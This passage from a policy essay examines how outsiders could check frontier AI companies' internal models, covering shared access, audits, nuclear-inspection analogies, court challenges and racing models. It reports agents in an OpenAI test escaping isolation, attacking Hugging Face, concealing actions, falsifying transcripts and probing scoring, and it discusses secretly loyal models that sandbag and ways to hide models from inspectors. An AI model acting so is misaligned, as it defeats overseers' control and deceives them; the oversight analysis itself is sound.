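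The White House then objected to a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But in June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received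 access.

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

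Repairs were slower when the finder didn't own the code. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. In a wider count by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, about 6%. Both counts were made early in the usual 90-day repair period, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a public Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who controls the code. This is a practical reason to give access to the people who can act on what they find.

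Each repair also removes a flaw that an insider could exploit. If Glasswing had covered the software in the earlier story, the executive might not have been able to get into the directors' messages. But the programme didn't give anyone a rival strategist, or a way to check Anthropic's next model for secret loyalties.

Access has since widened, much as Davidson and colleagues proposed for cyber capabilities. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models for approved security work. The top tier is for risky tests on systems such as power grids, and by default each organisation can have no more than 25 approved users. Individual researchers who verify their identity can apply for the lowest tier, which includes newer Mythos models.

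### The same model with less computing power

Two people with the same model don't have equal capabilities if one can run a thousand times as many copies. Glasswing's credits came to about $2 million per organisation if split evenly among the first 50 or so. A researcher in the top tenth at OpenAI, using $7,000 of AI a day, would use about as much in a year. Partners could buy more, and a few own enormous data centres, but a legislative committee would find it much harder to get more computing power.

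How much a gap in computing power matters depends on the task. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a legislature has a thousandth of a company's computing power, and that what a user achieves grows as Cᵃ, where C is computing power. If a = 1, as might be roughly true of searching many separate programs for flaws, the legislature achieves a thousandth as much as the company. If a = 0.1, it achieves about half as much (0.001^0.1 ≈ 0.5).

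Davidson and colleagues suggest that strategy is closer to the second case, because adding people seems to help less there than in technological research. One very good adviser may be nearly as useful as a thousand. They also recommend rules against misuse where outsiders share a model but a few people control the computing power needed to get the best from it. Their argument about advisers is plausible for strategy but does not apply to AI research, where a company could use its extra computing power to train a better model and end the equality.

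Holders may also compete for the same computing power. When the White House opposed expanding Glasswing, it worried partly that serving 120 organisations would degrade the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the adviser David Sacks among officials who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint". Its later behaviour fits that answer, since besides the June expansion, it created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Even so, existing holders have a reason to keep newcomers out when they all share the same supply of computing power.

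### Leaks and misuse

If each holder had an independent 1% chance of misusing the model or letting someone steal access to it in a given year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be about 39% with 50 holders and 87% with 200. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Anthropic had to investigate possible unauthorised access when only about 50 organisations had the model.

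Supporters of sharing can reply that such a failure need not be disastrous. Someone who steals a login to a remote service doesn't get the weights, and the company can cancel the login and read the records of what the thief did. Withholding access is also less secure than it seems, because other developers catch up. Anthropic expected in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders needed a head start.

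But if rivals catch up that fast, exclusive access also ends without any sharing, which weakens the case for sharing as a protection against coups. Davidson and colleagues reply that a few months' lead could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. Their argument therefore depends on a fast-growing lead, unlike Glasswing's defensive purpose.

Checking an insider would take fewer holders than repairing the world's software. Davidson said in the interview that two separate developers would provide many of the benefits. A few well-chosen, independent holders may give most of the protection against a coup, but each additional holder still raises the risk of a leak.

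### Who chooses the holders

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. That is sensible for a security programme but would be a poor way to choose people to restrain Anthropic. The partners named at launch were companies and a software foundation, and the public bodies that journalists identified were mostly security agencies. Some partners also do business with Anthropic. The Decoder mentions deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing power. None of this suggests bad faith, but an executive planning a coup would be unlikely to choose partners who might resist it, such as opposition legislators.

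Whoever grants access can also take it away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its current programme if it sees violations of its policies, and it reviews applications to the top tier with the US government. After export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable, the company restored it to a set of US organisations only once the government had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Company executives and heads of state, two of the groups that Davidson and colleagues most fear, therefore control access.

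They propose that governments require companies in advance to share capabilities, through legislation, regulation and the terms of government contracts. If a law named the eligible offices, such as the leaders of each major party, an executive could not quietly leave one out. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing's. Either arrangement would be better than the developer choosing alone, though a government intent on a coup might ignore the law.

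A legislator would also have difficulty using a company's model against the company. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. That is a good precaution with a penetration tester, but a politician who asked the model how to defeat the company's executives would be leaving the plan on the company's servers. Anthropic intends to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would help.

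The model might also be disloyal. Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal system could help its master fully while deliberately underperforming for everyone else, or give opponents misleading advice. The legislator would then have formal access to the same model as the executives but be worse off for trusting it. Davidson's remedy is a second developer that builds its models separately, so that each company's AI can audit the other's and a legislator can put the same question to both. This remedy depends on the second developer staying close to the frontier, but Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink.

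## The case for reports checked by outside inspectors

An inspector could have exposed the executive's story about the coding assistant without giving anyone outside the company unrestricted use of the model. A few days of testing would probably have shown that the model could break into networks. Some people therefore favour inspection as a middle course between reporting and sharing. Each inspector could leak something, but a small supervised team is a much smaller risk than fifty organisations using the model every day.

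### False reports and missing models

The executive could also deceive the board by leaving the model out of the report and describing a real coding assistant instead. Inspectors who tested every model in the report would find that each one matched its description and would approve it.

More thorough inspection helps inspectors catch a false report, but not a missing model. Suppose one in 10,000 sessions with an internal model involves misuse, and inspectors recognise misuse when they see it. If they read 1,000 sessions at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding a case (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If they read 30,000, the chance is about 95%. But if the executive uses a model that isn't on the list, or one that keeps no logs, the chance is zero however many sessions they read.

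A report can also leave out a modified copy of a declared model, which is a less obvious omission. The company may declare its best model and let inspectors test it, while the executive uses a copy that a trusted engineer has retrained to comply with every request. Making the copy takes far less computing power than training the original did, and it can be done without telling most of the people who work on the original.

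A regulator is unlikely to notice the gap without help, and neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law provides for independent verification, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

### What inspectors would need

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their internal deployments. The auditors would have access to models, training processes, computing records, internal decisions and staff. Each kind of access would help with a different part of the executive's case.

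Inspectors can learn what a model can do by querying it. To find its most dangerous abilities, they need a version without refusals and skill at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing power to bring out a model's abilities. A careless test could make the claim that the model is just a coding assistant look true. Inspectors must also confirm that they are testing the same model that staff use. Even a perfect test wouldn't show who has used the model or why.

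Usage logs are the most direct evidence of misuse, since they could contain the request to read the directors' messages. Training logs record how the company made a model and whether anyone retrained it later, so they might reveal the private copy. Both kinds of log are only as reliable as the system that keeps them, and an executive may be able to switch that system off.

Inspectors can use computing records to check whether the logs are complete. They track how the company used its computing power and look for unexplained use, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The logs, idle time and repairs account for 7 million of them. The remaining 200,000 are less than 3% of the total and could easily be a bookkeeping error. But if one copy of the model needs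 eight chips, they could also run about 35 copies all month. In a company with a million chips, the same percentage would be enough for about 3,500 copies.

Interviews can help explain such a gap. The engineers who allocate machines may remember an odd request from an executive, and other staff can say whether people follow the written policy. Inspectors should choose whom they interview, because executives would offer their most loyal staff. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. They propose that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason.

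To limit leaks, inspectors could do the most sensitive work on company premises or on monitored devices. But the company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare its models for the next round.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lower two can find mistakes and carelessness, but only the upper two are designed to deal with deliberate deception.

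| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed models, any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, computing records, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems, sophisticated fraud |
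| 3, high | Several years; all models, detailed logs, all relevant staff | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Small hidden training runs, secret systems with safeguards removed | Entirely new methods of evasion |

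Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level would reliably find a model that the company had left out of its report. Level 3 might not find the executive's private copy either, because inspectors at that level look for major training runs, and retraining a copy is a minor one. Finding the private copy would call for level 4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026. They thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

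Level 2 would still hinder the executive. Inspectors would probably catch a false description, so the executive would have to hide the model altogether. That would require finding machines that inspectors won't ask about and engineers who will keep quiet, and each additional person involved could reveal the secret.

Audits cost little by the AI industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. By comparison, the heaviest AI users at OpenAI can each use more than $1 million worth of AI in a year.

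Under the plan, the full audit report would go to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. For cases like the executive's, this would need to change so that inspectors can reach the other recipients before an executive they suspect.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of undeclared activity before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each country declares its material, and the agency inspects it. In *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Rockwood writes that for about 20 years the agency in practice concentrated on declared material at declared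 sites.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went twice a year to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, where the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992). Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it close to the places the inspectors visited (US Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). The agency learned of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had ordered much more intrusive inspections.

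Iraq said its plant at Tarmiya was for making electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that the power supply was far too large for that. The plant was actually for enriching uranium. The inspectors also had intelligence from governments. On an unannounced visit to a military camp, they caught nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment out of a rear exit. Iraq then admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. An AI inspector could notice a mismatch like the one at Tarmiya if a company used a tenth of its chips for what it called a coding assistant.

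In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and regular access to more places so they can look for undeclared activity earlier. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the agency already had the right to look for anything undeclared. Rockwood argues that the original agreements let inspectors check whether declarations were complete, and that the protocol merely supplied better tools. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, calls this a revisionist reading that dates from after the Gulf War. Some governments had thought that inspectors should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions", according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). A law on AI inspections could avoid this dispute by giving inspectors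 an explicit right to search for models that the company hasn't declared.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works fairly well for training a frontier model, which, like enriching uranium, takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and many staff. It works badly for a model that already exists, because an insider can copy the weights and run them on the machines that serve ordinary customers, where a visitor to the data centre would see nothing unusual. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable unit for measuring a capability. Iraq also needed years to build its plants, whereas an executive might use a hidden model to do all the damage they intended in the weeks between two inspections.

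AI inspectors would have an easier job in one respect. A company has to obey the courts of the country it operates in, so it shouldn't take a war to force it to let inspectors in. This advantage disappears if the government is part of the plot.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The most ambitious inspection of internal models so far was voluntary. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR's earlier reviews relied more on documents and conversation. For example, when reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received internal papers and written answers and interviewed key employees.

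METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, as Charnock and colleagues describe. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

METR's main conclusions were about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

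Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts model access and tokens from companies. Some of the evidence consisted of the companies' own statements, for instance that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible.

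Under these terms, METR could learn more than outsiders could have learned from any company's own report. It examined models that the public could not use, and because it didn't have to wait for a release, it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals. But the assessment was about loss of control, as METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, makes clear. An executive's secret project would not count as a rogue deployment, because a human would know about it and have permitted it. The reassuring finding about large deployments doesn't apply to such a project either, because it depends on the company investigating, which the executive could prevent.

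METR had much of the access it would need to study insiders as well, including information on internal use, so a future assessment could cover them.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, roughly a third of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production.

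Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they worked out how the attack developed and why agents joined it, and found that some agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. An ordinary quarterly report is unlikely to contain that much detail.

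OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

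OpenAI at first gave METR's investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much larger one. METR then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

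The check was possible because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either. Inspectors could likewise compare computing records with usage logs to look for an executive's hidden sessions. They would need to get the two from different people, since an executive who controlled both could make them agree. Records can also be wrong even if the company doesn't tamper with them. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

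### Whether companies have reason to mislead

Inspections may not be worth the trouble if companies report honestly without them. Charnock and colleagues see only weak incentives to mislead, and they rely on the written record to keep companies honest. That record includes the risk framework that California's law requires large developers to publish.

A written record makes a lie easier to punish but does little to expose it, particularly when the lie concerns a model that outsiders have never seen. A company that thinks only about money will be tempted to lie when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 2%, any gain above $2 million is enough. If inspections raise the chance to 50%, the gain has to exceed $50 million.

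Charnock and colleagues are probably right about most reports from most companies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since they want stronger external oversight and cite METR's assessment of the four companies as an example. They also point out that a company that must publish what it finds may avoid examining its own practices too closely, and can then truthfully say it knows of nothing wrong. Inspectors who set their own questions could examine the practices the company had avoided.

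### Inspectors who need an invitation

METR's two large inspections of 2026 happened because companies agreed to them. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It said these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

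Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, were harsher. One argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the investigators again. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, with a law compelling companies to grant it after sufficiently serious incidents. METR has itself urged companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

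The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to make inspections compulsory, not to reject them. An executive with something to hide would not invite METR, or would offer it seven harmless questions. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, using standards that the government approves, and at the upper two levels they would require someone other than the company to pay. These measures won't help much unless the law gives inspectors a right of entry.

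A right of entry is of little use without people qualified to exercise it. Inspectors need to understand AI, computer security and how companies make decisions, and most people who understand AI can earn far more at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in the companies they would inspect. Excluding all of them might leave too few inspectors, so they would let shareholders work on an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead one. They also suggest training academics to fill some of the gap. Auditing firms in other fields often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their fees, which would be difficult in an industry with so few frontier developers.

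AI can make up for a shortage of inspectors, but the Hugging Face inquiry showed the drawbacks. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in full, so they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits to have AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The danger would be greater in a case of insider misuse, because the executive under investigation might control the model the inspectors used to read the logs. Inspectors should therefore bring an AI system from a different developer, and the company would have to let that system read its most confidential records.

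## The case against compulsory disclosure

An inspector with a right of entry could read a company's most valuable secrets, and even an ordinary report would contain some of them. Opponents of a legal duty to disclose can accept that insiders could misuse an internal-only model and still argue that a report would help competitors, thieves and the officials who receive it, some of whom might do more harm than the insiders. A company that discloses voluntarily can leave out information that would be dangerous for others to know, but it can also leave out evidence of an executive's misconduct. Opponents therefore have to show that the dangers of compulsory disclosure are serious and that no limit on who reads the report would reduce them enough.

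### Trade secrets and research plans

Compulsory disclosure could reduce the reward for research, because competitors could learn about a better way to train models without paying for the failed attempts that led to it. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, list several items that could hurt a company if disclosed. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal its research strategy. A description of how an internal model relates to the public ones could alert competitors to a large training run long before any release. A list of the tasks the model does could reveal the company's working methods, or a use for AI that nobody else has thought of.

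They propose different remedies for different items. Auditors and regulators would learn immediately which family a model belongs to, and the public would learn after a short delay. For computing power, a company could publish normalised figures, such as the percentage change since the last quarter, instead of the number of chips. Anthropic has already published a similar figure, a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that the model was valuable without revealing how anyone used it. Companies could describe tasks publicly in general terms and require outsiders who needed the details to sign confidentiality agreements.

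Charnock and colleagues admit that these measures can protect a company from bad publicity but not from a regulator's disapproval. That is a weak objection to a reporting duty, which exists partly so that a regulator can disapprove. The staff time required is a fairer objection. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect a company to spend most of it at the start, drawing up an inventory of its internal models, which a board worried about undeclared models would want anyway.

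### xAI's challenge to a California law

The trade-secret objection has had one prominent test in court, xAI's challenge to a California law on training data. Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the datasets' sources and size and whether the company bought or licensed them. The law covers only systems available to Californians, so it doesn't require companies to disclose anything about internal-only models. But a court that accepted xAI's arguments against it might accept them against other disclosure laws too.

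xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and the next day published a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's lawyers argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" while telling consumers little they want to know. They made three constitutional claims. The law took the company's property, its trade secrets, without compensation. It forced the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. And it was too vague for anyone to know how much detail would satisfy it.

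On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had written about the industry in general and had not identified anything distinctive about its own data. xAI also weakened its claim that the law was vague by using the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

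xAI's speech claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI product to use. Courts give governments more room to regulate commercial speech than other speech, but the state must still show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but the court could suspend the law only if xAI was likely to win.

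xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for one company, but legal experts told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that the ruling could endanger disclosure laws across the country. On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be relaxed about laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

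A company fighting a duty to report on internal-only models would have a better case than xAI in two respects. It could name a specific secret, such as an unannounced model with an unexpected ability. It could also argue that the report isn't commercial speech, because nobody outside the company can buy the model, so no customer needs help choosing it.

The second argument is much weaker if the report goes to a regulator rather than the public. The main precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report their prices and costs to the state. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes from the case that a duty to report to the government faces the strictest review only if it makes a company state a political or ideological view. Confidential filing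 therefore protects trade secrets and makes the law more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

The law could still change. One of the *Stolfi* judges dissented on the free-speech question, and the manufacturers' association, PhRMA (2026), petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case. PhRMA describes the Ninth Circuit's rule as covering "product-specific" information, and a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a model the company never means to sell, because it isn't a product.

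Compulsory disclosure may also produce reports too vague to be useful, as the summaries that companies have published under the California law suggest. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and adds that collection began around 2018. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect, but it is hard to see how a rival or a customer could use OpenAI's summary. If companies described their internal models in as little detail, they would keep their secrets, and so would the executive from the earlier sections. A detailed report to a few people would do more to restrain insiders than a vague one to everybody.

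### What a thief could learn

A report that an unreleased AI model breaks into networks far better than any public one would show a foreign intelligence service which model to steal. If the company also disclosed that five people could retrain the model, the service would know how few people it had to identify and then bribe or blackmail. A description of the company's monitoring would help the service avoid getting caught. A theft would also harm many people outside the company, because a thief would have no reason to keep the model's safeguards.

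Charnock and colleagues reply that only some safety information is dangerous in this way. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness. Details of the monitors and classifiers that catch misuse are riskier, so they would go only to trusted recipients, through the kind of encrypted transfer that auditors in other industries already use. The public would get a redacted version.

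Confidential filing depends on the recipient's own security. A regulator that collects reports from every frontier developer holds sensitive information about all of them, and its offices might be easier to break into than any one company's. The best protection is to leave out whatever the regulator doesn't need. A company can report that five people have access without naming them, and can report whether their use is logged without describing the logging system. Inspectors who need more detail can read it at the company without taking copies.

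Companies also weaken this objection when they publicize what their unreleased models can do. After OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, intelligence services could tell that the model was worth stealing without seeing a regulator's files.

### A race in which everyone can see the gap

The theory behind the racing objection comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

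A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster when e = 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest level at which the team behind gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To overtake, the team behind would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it about a 5% chance of a success worth 1, or 0.05 on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 25% chance of an outcome worth 0.2, which is also 0.05 on average. If the leader took any more care, the team behind would gain by overtaking,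 so the leader stays at 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster.

With a gap of 0.6, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. With a gap of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution. Enmity matters just as much. If it were 0.3, a gap of only 0.2 would allow a safety level of about 0.67.

The effect of a disclosure law depends on all the gaps that might come to light, large and small. Averaged over them, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

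| What each team knows | Capability matters less (µ = 1) | Capability matters more (µ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 58.7% | 34.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest and that more information increases the danger. But a company that tests its own models already knows its own capability, so a disclosure law would move it from the second row to the third. That move lowers the risk slightly when µ is 1 but raises it by nearly eight percentage points when µ is 2. The effect changes from a reduction to an increase at a µ of about 1.5.

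Secrecy helps at high µ, when the range of capabilities is wide, because it changes which teams gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rarer as the range widens. If both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader will gamble when the other team is close behind.

### When luck can decide the race

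In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the competitor with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology, in which luck also plays a part. Decisiveness, m, determines how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)). With a lead of 0.2, that is about 55% when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

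Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness (m) is high. In an illustration with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to the chance of winning for even close rivals to risk it. A state that learns it is far behind also tends to compete less, whereas one that only suspects it is behind may gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of great-power races, a weak laggard in some cases also holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up.

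Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, but it still had more than 1,000 by 1965. A truthful, credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented much of this build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, instead spurred competition because it was a real demonstration by a close rival. The United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. A few chosen cases can only illustrate a model, but the missile example is a good argument for checking what companies report, since an unverified boast led to the build-up.

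The disagreement between the two papers therefore depends mostly on how much luck affects who wins. For disclosure to increase the danger, small leads must reliably win, capability must vary widely, and competitors must strongly dislike each other's success. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be less decisive in new fields and more decisive near the end of a race or where a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI could fit either description. But if a company's lead compounds because its AI speeds up its own research, even a small lead could become decisive. Public disclosure would then be most likely to worsen the race in the same circumstances that make exclusive access most dangerous.

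Both papers also start by assuming that only the winner's precautions matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the competitors took less care, because each bore less of the harm from its own risks. That version is closer to internal deployment, where a company in second place can still lose control of a model.

### Keeping capability reports from rivals

Neither model includes a regulator that can act on what it learns. Suppose the law in the worked case required a safety level of at least 0.7. The leader, 0.2 ahead, could then raise its safety to 0.9, because the team behind could no longer overtake it without breaking the law. The risk of disaster would fall from 75% to 10%. Nobody can measure safety precisely enough to enforce such a minimum, but a regulator could hardly try without reports.

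The regulator doesn't have to pass companies' reports on to their competitors. If the reports are confidential, each company still knows only its own capability, and the race continues much as before. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential reporting for figures on computing power that might encourage racing. They worry that a company that saw a competitor move a lot of its computing power to internal research would feel compelled to do the same.

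Normalised figures are better at protecting trade secrets than at keeping competitors from becoming alarmed. A company that reads that a competitor has doubled its internal use of AI can be alarmed without knowing how many chips are involved. Delaying disclosure works better, because an old figure is a poor guide to the present gap between them. But the delay must apply only to the public. A director who hears about a misused model six months late may be unable to do anything about it, while a competitor may still learn something useful from the same news.

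Publishing safety practices can also lower standards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company might excuse its own weak controls by citing a competitor whose controls are worse. A regulator that sees everyone's reports can compare them without giving anyone that excuse.

### One privileged reader

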